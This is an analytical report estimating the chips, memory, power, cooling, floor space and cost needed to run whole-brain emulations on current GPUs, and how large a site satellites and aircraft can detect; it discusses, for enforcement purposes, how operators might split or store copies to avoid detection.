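Programmers could shrink the state by storing it in 16-bit numbers. These have only about three significant digits, which is probably enough for a current that fades within milliseconds. They are too coarse for slow learning, because if a synapse strengthens by one part in ten thousand at a time, each change would be lost to rounding. A cautious design might store four of each synapse's seven numbers at 16 bits and three at 32. Each synapse would then take 20 bytes, for a total of 3.4 petabytes, or 42,500 chips.

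To go much lower, the program would have to delete synapses. Many synapses are weak, and removing the weakest half would reduce the requirement to about 21,000 H100s. Getting to 10,000 would mean removing three quarters of them. Nobody has shown that an emulated person's memories and character would survive this, and some of the deleted synapses may be ones the person would later have strengthened. By this arithmetic, an emulation that learns could fit on 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, but any figure below about 40,000 depends on compression that no one has tested on a brain.

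### What large simulations have achieved

No run so far comes close to meeting these conditions, but some are large enough to check the arithmetic against. The table lists four projects. Feng and colleagues list the hardware used to run a mouse cortex model, which the University of Electro-Communications (2025) helped to build, on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. The figure for the model's speed is less certain than the rest because it comes from a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). Futurism describes the plans for JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany.

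| Project | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Computing time per simulated second | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, human scale | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 seconds | Learning, spike delays, most receptor types |
| LineShine, human scale | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 36,864 processors | Not stated in the abstract | An individual's measured wiring |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | About 32 seconds | The rest of the brain |
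| JUPITER, human cortex | 20 billion | 100 trillion | No count given | No figure yet | Only a scaling test so far |

The Fudan group's simulation ran more slowly when the network was more active. A simulated second took 65 seconds of computing when neurons fired 7 times per second and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. Extending the trend to zero suggests that a silent network would still have taken 45 to 50 seconds, so a quieter brain would not have brought the machine near real time. If speed had scaled perfectly with the number of GPUs, the group would have needed about 910,000 of them to run in real time at 7 firings per second. Those were older chips with 16 gigabytes each, and an H100 would do better, but the result shows that a machine with enough memory would not necessarily be fast enough.

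Lu and colleagues report that GPU memory determined how many neurons they could place on each chip. The GPUs had 224 terabytes in total, which is less than 5 bytes for each of the 47.8 trillion synapses, even if the memory held nothing else. (The paper's averages for each brain region imply only 24 trillion synapses, half the stated total, which would allow about 9 bytes each.) The simulation fit in this memory because it did not need a separate record of every connection. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) describes the Fudan system as working "without storing individual synapse information". The group drew synaptic strengths from statistical distributions fitted to brain scans.

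Feng and colleagues went further. Their program regenerates many synapses whenever it needs them, using a random-number procedure that gives the same result each time. This saves memory when the wiring is random, but it would not work for an emulation, whose connections come from one person's brain and follow no such formula. Even if a formula could produce a good first guess, the program would have to store every difference from it, including each change the emulation made by learning. Both human-scale runs therefore avoided what would be an emulation's largest use of memory.

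Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, were more optimistic about the hardware. They noted that the Fudan model had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the speed of an exascale machine (10^18 FLOP/s). They concluded that today's largest supercomputers are roughly big enough to model every synapse. At the Fudan group's efficiency, though, such a machine would take at least a minute to simulate each second of brain activity.

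Feng and colleagues' simulation on LineShine ran at 1.1% of the hardware's peak speed. It sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s on 18,432 nodes with a combined peak of about 2.2 × 10^18. Software accounts for some of the gap, because the field has far less experience than AI companies in running one program across thousands of chips. *Scalable Construction* found that no GPU program had yet scaled simple spiking networks to whole clusters while also meeting neuroscientists' requirements for accuracy. Better programs could therefore raise the speed considerably, though nobody has shown by how much.

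The Fugaku model is much smaller but far more detailed. It represents each neuron as a branching tree of compartments. Each node of the computer handled only about 62 neurons, so memory capacity was probably not the main constraint. Feng and colleagues report an estimated speed of 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If that applies to the run that was 32 times slower than real time, running in real time would need 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The 2025 report's estimate for the entire mouse brain, which has about eight times as many neurons, is only 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

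Scaling the Fugaku figure by the number of neurons gives about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a human brain. This is too high, because most human neurons are the small, simple cells of the cerebellum. Counting only the 16 billion neurons in the cortex gives 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or about six million H100s running at full speed. At this level of detail, arithmetic needs far more chips than memory does. Wang and Aimone similarly suggested that branches and learning might eventually make neurons require more computation to simulate than synapses.

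The mouse model is still not an emulation. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes it as a cortex in its resting state. Anton Arkhipov, an institute researcher on the project, told GeekWire that the run demonstrated technical feasibility, but that a biologically realistic model would need much more experimental data. He thought simulations at the scale of a monkey brain were now achievable. The Allen Institute expects a human emulation to need something like an entire dedicated data centre.

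JUPITER may provide the next test. In late 2025, its team showed that a network the size of the human cortex could be scaled up to run there, but they had not yet run the full simulation. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, an overview of four leading projects on the machine in 2026, does not include that simulation. The brain project it covers uses AI to analyse images of brain tissue and does not simulate neurons.

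### Neuromorphic chips and cheaper memory

Neuromorphic chips are processors built to behave like networks of neurons. They usually keep memory next to the circuits that use it and do most of their work only when spikes arrive. This design suits brain emulation much better than a GPU's does. Neuromorphic chips can be very fast on small networks. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a paper reporting that one system, neuroAIx, ran a model of a small patch of cortex 20 times faster than real time.

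Capacity is the weakness. Zanichelli and colleagues report that IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, had a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Hala Point, a much newer system that Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 Hala Points would have as many neurons as a human brain, but 170 trillion synapses would take more than 1,300:

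170 × 10^12 ÷ 128 × 10^9 ≈ 1,330 systems

The gap arises because Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron, and a human brain has about 2,000. Hala Point's figures are also design capacities, so they do not show that 1,330 systems could work together as one brain. Long-range connections between the systems would bring back the problem of delivering spikes on time. Lu and colleagues named those connections, along with insufficient hardware, as obstacles to simulating a human brain on neuromorphic machines. Wang and Aimone think the field may still have to shift towards neuromorphic hardware, because GPUs work best when all neurons are alike, whereas real neurons vary. Both work at Sandia, which has invested in the approach.

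Using cheaper memory looks like a more direct way to reduce the number of processors. The fast memory on an H100 is expensive and limited, whereas ordinary computer memory is slower but much larger. Each LineShine node has 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory. With two processors per node, the 3 to 5 petabytes for an emulation that learns would fit on about 5,200 to 8,700 nodes, or 10,400 to 17,400 processors, without deleting any synapses.

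It is unclear whether such a machine could keep up with real time. LineShine had enough ordinary memory for about 94 bytes per synapse in the model that Feng and colleagues ran, but they still chose to regenerate synapses, perhaps partly because reading them from slow memory would have taken too long. NVIDIA, which makes JUPITER's GPUs, reports that a simulation of a quantum computer there can spill data from GPU memory into ordinary memory with minimal loss of speed, but a program that handles billions of scattered spikes may read memory in a much less convenient pattern. A convincing test would store a separate, changeable record for every synapse of a large network, keep most of those records in ordinary memory, and measure how far the simulation fell behind real time.

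## How much power, cooling, space and money would one emulation take?

A busy H100 accounts for about 1.3 kilowatts of facility power, nearly twice what the chip uses on its own. An emulation that programmers had compressed to fit on 20,000 of them would draw about 26 megawatts. As the emulation becomes more detailed, the power required at the same rate per chip soon exceeds the output of whole power grids.

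### Power per chip

NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. Each server holds eight chips, along with ordinary processors, memory and fans. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts per server, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. It also lists the expected power of everything in a cluster of 127 servers, including switches, storage and management machines. The total is 1.41 megawatts for 1,016 chips, so the equipment outside the servers adds only about 0.11 kilowatts per chip.

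In practice, servers draw less power than their rating. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues metered a server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States for *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024). It drew a median of 7.9 kilowatts while training a language model, and at most 8.5 kilowatts in a test that pushed every component to its limit. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy Estimation* (2025) adds measurements from a second site and from jobs run on several servers at once. The highest average there was 7.8 kilowatts. A busy chip and its share of the server therefore use about 1 kilowatt.

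Cooling and electrical losses come on top. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, multiplies the power of the computing equipment by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most other operators. With the lower factor:

(0.99 + 0.11) kW × 1.2 ≈ 1.3 kW per chip

The higher factor gives 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Other published figures are close to this range. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, assumes 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kilowatt each. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts 100,000 H100s at about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and 150 with servers and network. A designer has to allow for more, because a site running every component at its rated maximum would draw 2 kilowatts per chip with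 the 1.4 factor.

### Removing the heat

Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat inside the building. NVIDIA's planning guide lists a server's heat output as equal to its electrical input, and specifies an airflow of at least 4.4 cubic metres per minute for each kilowatt. The computing equipment in a 26-megawatt facility would use about 22 megawatts. Cooling it with air would take about 98,000 cubic metres a minute, or the volume of an Olympic swimming pool every second and a half.

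The equipment that carries the heat outdoors changes with the load. Koopmanschap and Barten describe three sizes:

- **100 kilowatts (about 100 H100s).** The computers fit in a 12-metre container. Two to six cooling units stand between the racks and pass heat to outdoor condensers, as in ordinary commercial air conditioning.
- **1 megawatt (about 1,000).** Manufacturers' designs use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. They chill water for the building and blow the heat into the outside air.
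- **10 megawatts (about 10,000).** Operators generally install large water-cooled chiller plants or rows of cooling towers, which get rid of heat by evaporating water. This equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts.

Some very large sites still use air cooling. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, can remove about 210 megawatts of heat. One of these towers, which has two fans, each 5.5 metres across, could cool a 20,000-chip emulation.

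### From level of detail to megawatts

Each row of the table is for one copy running at real-time speed. The number of chips is the computing requirement divided by 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, the H100's speed on 32-bit numbers, except in the 20,000-chip row, where memory determines the number. Power is the number of chips times 1.3 kilowatts.

| Requirement | What it stands for | H100s | Facility power | Comparison |
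|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | Carlsmith's estimate for matching a brain's performance | 15 | 20 kW | 16 American homes |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Spiking neurons, 2008 estimate | 15,000 | 20 MW | Two large hospital campuses |
| Memory for a compressed emulation | Event-driven program that skips idle synapses | 20,000 | 26 MW | 2% of the largest AI data centre |
| 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s | Clock-driven program, simple synapses | 209,000 | 270 MW | A fifth of the largest AI data centre |
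| 10^22 FLOP/s | 10,000 compartments per neuron | 150 million | 190 GW | Nearly 40% of US electricity use |
| 10^25 FLOP/s | Small molecules throughout every cell | 150 billion | 190 TW | Ten times humanity's energy use |

The comparisons assume that an average American home draws 1.2 kilowatts, the United States about 500 gigawatts of electricity, and humanity about 20 terawatts of energy in all forms. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a large hospital campus can draw 10 megawatts. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists is Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic. Its computing equipment has a capacity of 1,037 megawatts, and cooling brings the total to about 1.24 gigawatts.

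The first row does not describe an emulation. Fifteen H100s hold 1.2 terabytes, about a thousandth of what a brain's state requires.

### How wrong the figures could be

The number of operations is by far the largest uncertainty. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, warns that choosing an operation count and converting it to energy "will give you any answer you want". He cites the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who claimed in 2015 that a computer equal to the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of all the power humanity uses. Sandberg calculated that Krauss must have assumed about 4 × 10^20 operations per second, since the world's computers at the time used an average of 25 billionths of a joule per operation. Six million H100 chips could run the same load on 7.8 gigawatts, about 1,300 times less power, so Krauss's figure depended on inefficient computers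 as well as a high operation count.

Chips also rarely run at full speed, and the LineShine run reached only 1.1% of peak. At 10% of peak, the clock-driven emulation would need two million H100s and up to 2.7 gigawatts, more than twice the capacity of the New Carlisle site. Power use would probably rise by a smaller factor than the number of chips, because chips use less electricity while waiting for data. Latif and colleagues measured 1.9 kilowatts for an idle server and 4.7 kilowatts for one whose chips were busy 36% of the time.

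The estimate could also be too high if programmers find a way to use the H100's fast 16-bit circuits despite the brain's sparse connections. The clock-driven load would then need 14,000 chips drawing 18 megawatts, though that many chips would have too little memory to hold an uncompressed brain.

Facility power per chip is much better known. With the 20,000 chips of the memory-limited case, the site would draw about 17 megawatts if the chips were as lightly loaded as the 36% server, 40 megawatts if they ran at maximum rating in a less efficient building, and about 8 megawatts even if they were idle.

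The estimate of 20,000 chips in that case is less certain because it assumes that programmers can delete about half of the synapses without harming the person. Keeping them all would take around 42,500 chips and 55 megawatts. Frequent firing could raise the requirement further by increasing memory traffic, but Sandberg reports that an average above 3.1 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the brain consumes. At three spikes per second, memory traffic alone would require 36,000 to 108,000 chips and 47 to 140 megawatts.

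Newer chips lower all of these figures somewhat. Epoch AI's data for Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, imply that its computing equipment needs 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.4 kilowatts for H100s at their rated maximum. But Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, and 8-bit arithmetic is of little use to an emulation.

### Levels that rule out a hidden site

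A site with the capacity of New Carlisle could power about 950,000 H100s, which together perform 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s at full speed. Any emulation that needs more than this to run in real time would require a larger facility than any AI company has built. A cortex as detailed as the one in the Fugaku mouse simulation would take about six million chips and 8 gigawatts, more than six times the capacity of New Carlisle.

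The world does not have enough chips to run an emulation at 10^22 FLOP/s, however skilled the operator is at concealment. It would need 150 million H100s, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. It would also draw ten times as much power as the 96 data centres that Epoch AI covers, which have a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts. At 10^25 FLOP/s, there is not enough energy. If an emulation needs thousands of compartments per neuron, or chemistry throughout each cell, no one can secretly run a copy at real-time speed on today's hardware.

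The power needed to emulate learning that depends on molecules at the synapses varies greatly with the complexity of the reaction equations. The least demanding version, with 30 substances per synapse and simple equations, needs 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 450,000 chips and 580 megawatts. If the equations take a hundred times more computation, the power requirement rises to 58 gigawatts.

The simpler emulations would need tens to hundreds of megawatts, which companies routinely supply to a single data centre, so the power requirement does not by itself rule out a hidden site.

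### Floor space and price

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in about 2,000 square metres, so the emulation's 20,000 would take about 4,000, a little over half a football pitch. NVIDIA's planning guide allows a tighter layout, with 256 chips in ten racks, or 790 racks for the whole emulation. If each rack takes 2.5 to 3 square metres, including its share of the aisles, they would occupy 2,000 to 2,400 square metres. That layout puts more than 40 kilowatts of servers in one rack, so a building with weaker cooling might hold only one server per rack and need more than three times the space. Cooling equipment, backup generators and the electrical substation would take up more ground outside.

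The machines could not be spread out freely, because NVIDIA's design limits its main network cables to 50 metres. The 2,500 servers would weigh about 326 tonnes.

For the purchase price, Epoch AI's model allows $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Of this, $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and power connections. These figures apply to the capacity an owner must install, which by Epoch AI's method is 1.45 kilowatts per H100:

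20,000 × 1.45 kW = 29 MW

29 MW × $38 million per MW ≈ $1.1 billion

Epoch AI also gives a rougher figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At that rate, a facility for the expected draw of 26 megawatts would cost about $0.8 billion. This is probably too low, because the owner has to build for peak draw. An emulation that kept all its synapses would cost about twice as much.

Electricity is a small part of the expense. Running at 26 megawatts all year uses 228 million kilowatt-hours. At an assumed price of 8 to 10 cents each for a large American customer, the yearly bill would be $18 million to $23 million. Spreading the purchase price over five years adds $160 million to $220 million a year. Together they total $20,000 to $28,000 for each hour the emulation runs, before staff, repairs and interest. Renting would cost $40,000 an hour if each H100 rents for $2 an hour.

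An average American employee earns a little under $40 an hour, so an hour of emulated work would cost 500 to 1,000 times as much. It would still cost at least 100 times as much as an hour from a specialist who costs an employer $200 an hour. The gap would be wider if the emulation has to sleep, because the hardware costs nearly the same while it sleeps.

In Hanson's formula for wages, this hourly cost is h, the price of the hardware for one emulated brain. Copies cannot drive down human wages while h is hundreds of times higher than those wages, and nobody would build a farm on today's hardware to sell ordinary labour. An operator would need another reason to pay, such as wanting a particular person's knowledge or wanting to keep that person alive.

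### The brain's 20 watts

A living brain runs on about 20 watts, so the 26-megawatt emulation would use 1.3 million times as much power. Sandberg reports an estimate by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that 10 of the brain's 20 watts go to spikes (about 10^11 per second, at 10^-10 joules each) and 10 to signals across synapses (10^15 per second, at 10^-14 joules each).

An H100 running at full speed uses about 2 × 10^-11 joules per arithmetic operation, including its share of the facility's energy use. This is 2,000 times the energy of a signal crossing a synapse, and an event-driven program may need a hundred operations to calculate the effect of one signal. Even so, simulating the synapses would use only about 0.3 of the 26 megawatts. Continuously updating the neurons, with five compartments each, would use about 10 megawatts, and the remaining 16 would go to chips needed mainly for their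 memory.

The brain's power use also limits how many bits it can erase. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts allow at most 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. (Sandberg uses a lower energy per bit and gets 1.6 × 10^22.) An emulation at 10^25 FLOP/s would perform over a thousand times as many operations per second. Most of them would calculate chemical reactions that happen in a living cell without any calculation.

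The brain runs on 20 watts, so no law of physics requires megawatts, and current chips are a poor match for the task. Sandberg thinks special-purpose hardware can cut power use by a factor of 10 to 100. If that saving applied to a whole emulation, including its memory, the power needed would fall from 26 megawatts to between 260 kilowatts and 2.6 megawatts.

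## How does a farm grow with more copies, and shrink with slower ones?

A second running copy needs nearly as much hardware as the first. It computes its own thoughts, so it needs its own processors, and its synapses change separately, so most of its memory must be separate too. At 20,000 H100s each, ten copies would draw about 260 megawatts and a hundred about 2.6 gigawatts. Sharing data between copies or running them slowly would not reduce these totals much on today's chips.

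### What copies could share

Copies of one person start with the same wiring, which a program could store once for all of them. Operating systems already do something similar with copy-on-write, in which two programs share a block of memory until one of them changes it and the system makes a separate version. A commenter in the forum thread *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101* applied the idea to emulations, and suggested that ending a copy that shares memory this way seems less like killing someone than deleting a complete copy does.

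Take an emulation that forms no long-term memories. Each synapse needs a four-byte label for the neuron it acts on and a two-byte strength, and neither changes. It also needs three two-byte numbers for its recent use, which change all the time. Copies can share the first six bytes but not the other six. With 170 trillion synapses:

First copy: 170 × 10^12 × 12 bytes = 2.04 petabytes, or 25,500 H100s

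Each further copy: 170 × 10^12 × 6 bytes = 1.02 petabytes, or 12,750 H100s

Ten copies would need about 140,000 chips instead of 255,000. The saving approaches half as the farm grows but never reaches it.

Even this assumes very efficient software, because copies can share memory but not arithmetic. With an event-driven program, each copy needs the peak speed of about 8,000 H100s. If each added copy comes with only 12,750 chips, the program has to use more than 60% of their peak speed. At 30%, each copy would need about 26,000 chips for arithmetic alone, and sharing the wiring would save nothing.

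Learning reduces the saving further. Synaptic strengths undergo lasting changes over minutes to hours, and synapses form and disappear over days to weeks, so eventually even the wiring differs between copies. A program could store the original strengths once and list only each copy's changes, but every entry would need a label identifying the synapse. With four bytes for the label and four for the new strength, the list takes more room than a complete set of strengths once more than half of the synapses have changed. Learning also requires extra numbers that are never the same in two copies. At 20 bytes per synapse, the first copy of an emulation that learns takes 42,500 chips. Later copies could share only the label, so even if it accounts for four of those bytes, each further copy takes 34,000 chips.

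Short-lived copies would diverge less. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) expects most work to go to "spurs", copies that begin at the start of a workday and end or retire by its close. Many of their tasks would take about an hour of experienced time. A farm of spurs could share more than a farm of long-lived copies, though each spur would still need its own processors.

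### Trading speed for size

A copy running at a tenth of real-time speed needs a tenth as much arithmetic each second. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed or less up to at least a million times human speed. The book's chapter *Scales* explains that a brain does an enormous number of slow things at once, so an operator can divide the work among more processors and finish it sooner. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. A program that needed 10,000 of these switching cycles to compute a neuron's firing could run about a million times faster than a brain. In his post *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson suggests that above the proportional range, each extra 1% of speed would add more than 1% to the cost, up to a physical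 limit at perhaps a billion times human speed.

At low speeds, memory dominates the cost. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains this with two emulations, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, so she needs about twice the computing power but about the same amount of memory. One can write this as

cost = m + k × s

where s is the speed relative to real time, m the cost of memory, and k the cost of processing at real-time speed. Slowing down saves little once s falls below m/k, the speed at which memory and processing cost the same. Hanson calls this the base speed. In his post *The Ghosts Of Em*, he uses Grace's figures to place it between 10^-14 and 10^-6 of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10^-10. At the middle estimate, an emulation would experience about a third of a second per century.

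On H100s the base speed is much higher, because nobody can buy an H100's memory without its processor. The compressed emulation needs 8,000 chips' worth of arithmetic at real-time speed and 800 at a tenth of that speed, but its state fills the memory of 20,000 chips at any speed. Slowing it down would reduce the power draw from 26 megawatts towards the site's idle draw of 8, but the building would stay the same size. Hanson's range comes from comparing the cost of storing a brain state with the cost of running one, so it fits a machine whose designer can add storage separately.

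To shrink the site, an operator would have to move most of the state into slower memory. A typical server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory and 2 terabytes of ordinary memory. About 600 such servers, with 4,800 chips and drawing at most 6 megawatts, could hold the whole compressed state. Fetching the data would then limit the speed. If each server's ordinary memory delivers 60 to 180 gigabytes of scattered data per second, the emulation would run roughly 40 to 110 times slower than real time. A year of experience would take at least four decades, so the copy would be useless for most work, but someone could still mistreat it.

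Flash drives hold far more for their size, but they wear out. If neurons fire once per second, then for each second of experience the program rewrites about as much data as the entire synaptic state. A drive rated for one full rewrite a day for five years would reach its limit after about half an hour of experience, unless the program gathered many changes in memory before saving them.

Time-sharing is a better way to get several slow copies. One machine could run ten copies in turn, each at full speed for a tenth of the time, while the other nine are stored on drives. Switching copies would require reloading 80 gigabytes into each chip, which would take well under a minute from fast local drives. Over a year, the machine could give hundreds of emulated people some hours of experience each, running one at a time. Enforcers who knew the machine's size could work out how many copies it runs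 at any moment, but not how many people it had run in total.

The 20,000 chips could reach at most about 2.5 times real-time speed. Beyond that, the number of chips has to rise with the speed, as Hanson expects, but delays in today's networks would prevent further gains long before a million times real-time speed. The program updates every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, so at 100 times real-time speed each step must finish in one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross a network. Hanson thinks a typical working emulation would run at 1,000 times human speed, which current machines cannot do at any price.

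### Dividing a farm among sites

The chips that run one emulation have to exchange spikes constantly. If each spike took four bytes and had to reach only 100 other chips, a brain whose neurons fire once per second would send 34 terabytes per second over the network. Two copies that work together need to exchange only speech, documents and video calls, as human colleagues do. A video call uses less than a megabyte per second, which an ordinary internet connection can carry.

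Slower emulations can be farther apart and still meet comfortably in virtual reality. Hanson calculates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed need to be within 15 kilometres of each other. At human speed, they could be 15,000 kilometres apart, about the distance from London to Perth in Australia.

The owner of 100 copies could therefore build one site of 2.6 gigawatts or 100 sites of 26 megawatts. Splitting the farm would need no new technique, because each emulation would run entirely in one place, whereas AI companies are still working out how to spread a single training run over distant sites. But every site would need its own staff, cooling, grid connection and full set of wiring data, since copies can share that data only within one machine.

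If an operator can run each copy at a separate site, a detection method has to find sites the size of one emulation, however large the whole farm is. A method that detects only sites using at least 100 megawatts would find 100 copies in one building but miss them at 100 separate sites that each use less. Dividing the farm does give enforcers more chances to find part of it. If a method had a 5% chance of finding each site, independently, it would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one of the 100. That discovery might lead to the rest through shared suppliers or payments, or the operator might lose only that copy.

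Splitting one emulation between sites would be harder. Some of its connections have to deliver a spike within 0.1 milliseconds, and light travels only about 20 kilometres through optical fibre in that time. The brain's long-range connections are slower and would tolerate more delay, but nobody has shown that a large brain model can run in separate pieces.

### Stored copies

A stored copy of an emulation that learns and keeps all its synapses takes up 3.4 petabytes, or about 115 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. The drives would fit in one cabinet and draw no power when switched off. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, they would cost $68,000, while the machine to run the copy would cost more than $2 billion. A 100-gigabit line could transmit the copy in a little over three days.

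Lawful stored copies might be common. Sandberg and Bostrom list back-up copies among the reasons individuals might want emulation, and Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of experienced time. At today's prices, each full archive of even the compressed emulation would fill $32,000 worth of drives, roughly 10 times the cost of renting the chips to run it for those five minutes. Saving only the changes since the last archive would cost less.

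Chip counts and electricity records would miss nearly all of these stored copies, and a thief can keep one in a cabinet until the hardware to run it becomes affordable. Hanson thinks strong global coordination could regulate copying, but only with strong surveillance, which he considers hard to manage. To find stored copies, that surveillance would have to cover the ordinary data storage that every business uses.

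### The most copies the world could run

The world's supply of chips limits the total number of copies that can run at once. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were in operation. If all 16 million had run only emulations, they could have supported about 800 copies at 20,000 chips each.

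The figure for the end of 2026 is a projection. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip sales by company, puts NVIDIA's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total, so all companies together shipped 4.5 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. At that rate, sales in 2026 would add about 33 million, bringing the cumulative total to 53 million. If chips take one quarter to install, about 42 million would be operating at the end of the year, enough for 2,100 copies.

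Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant. If sales only doubled each year, 39 million chips would be in operation, so the ceiling would stay near 2,000 copies. The table also shows how many copies would fit if each kept all its synapses and so needed 42,500 chips. The figure for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

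| Chips | H100-equivalents | Copies at 20,000 chips | Copies at 42,500 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 85 | 40 |
| World, in operation, end of 2025 | 16 million | 800 | 380 |
| World, in operation, end of 2026 (projected) | 42 million | 2,100 | 990 |
| World, all chips sold by end of 2026 (projected) | 53 million | 2,650 | 1,250 |

No operator could get all of these chips. Someone who secretly acquired 1% of the world's working stock at the end of 2026 could run about 21 copies, drawing 550 megawatts in total. Even the roughly two thousand copies that the whole stock could run would be too few to noticeably lower wages among billions of workers. The economic harms that worry Shulman would therefore require cheaper hardware, but theft and mistreatment are possible with a single copy.

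The ceiling depends on how well H100-equivalents measure what an emulation needs, and they leave out memory, which limits the compressed emulation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100s. The chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, or 83 per H100-equivalent, almost the same as an H100. NVIDIA's B300 counts as roughly 2.4 H100s and has 288 gigabytes, or 120 per H100-equivalent. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the B300 brought in most of NVIDIA's AI revenue by January 2026. If all the world's chips had as much memory for their speed as the B300, they could hold about 3,100 compressed emulations instead of 2,100. Fewer could run, because many chips are in clusters too small to hold one.

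## What size of facility can satellites and aircraft find?

Satellites can usually find a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts if its owner isn't trying to hide it, though that figure rests on one small test. An emulation compressed to fit on 20,000 H100s would draw about 26 megawatts, so a site running even one copy at real-time speed would exceed that limit. The smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary building from outside, and no camera can see the chips inside.

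### What an image shows

Most commercial satellites photograph reflected sunlight. According to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study from the Federation of American Scientists, an analyst can identify the main parts of a large data centre if each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. Counting the small fans on a chiller requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

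Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, which are rectangular boxes with fans on top, sit around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls. A substation connects the site to the grid and typically looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables, although in China and the United Arab Emirates it may be indoors. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

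Satellites and aircraft can follow a data centre's construction more easily than its operation. A large data centre takes 18 to 30 months to plan and build, and the clearing, foundations, steel frame and roof are visible from above. FAS compared images of a planned 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. Two fenced construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Open foundations can also show where the rows of racks will go. Once the roof is on, the main signs of activity are parked vehicles, which show only that staff are probably there. Archived images can still show how a finished building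 was built.

Aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across and capture a building from the side. In spring 2025, photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which had permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that aerial photographs still show only a building's exterior. A state can also close its airspace to aircraft, whereas satellites can pass overhead without permission.

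### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

Epoch AI's researchers usually start by reading company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases for hints of a location, then look for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched free satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

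Next they look for permits. Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the number and size of the generators, which often indicates how much power the site is designed to use. The researchers also buy sharper images and count the cooling units. They convert the count to power with two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

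facility power = IT power × peak PUE

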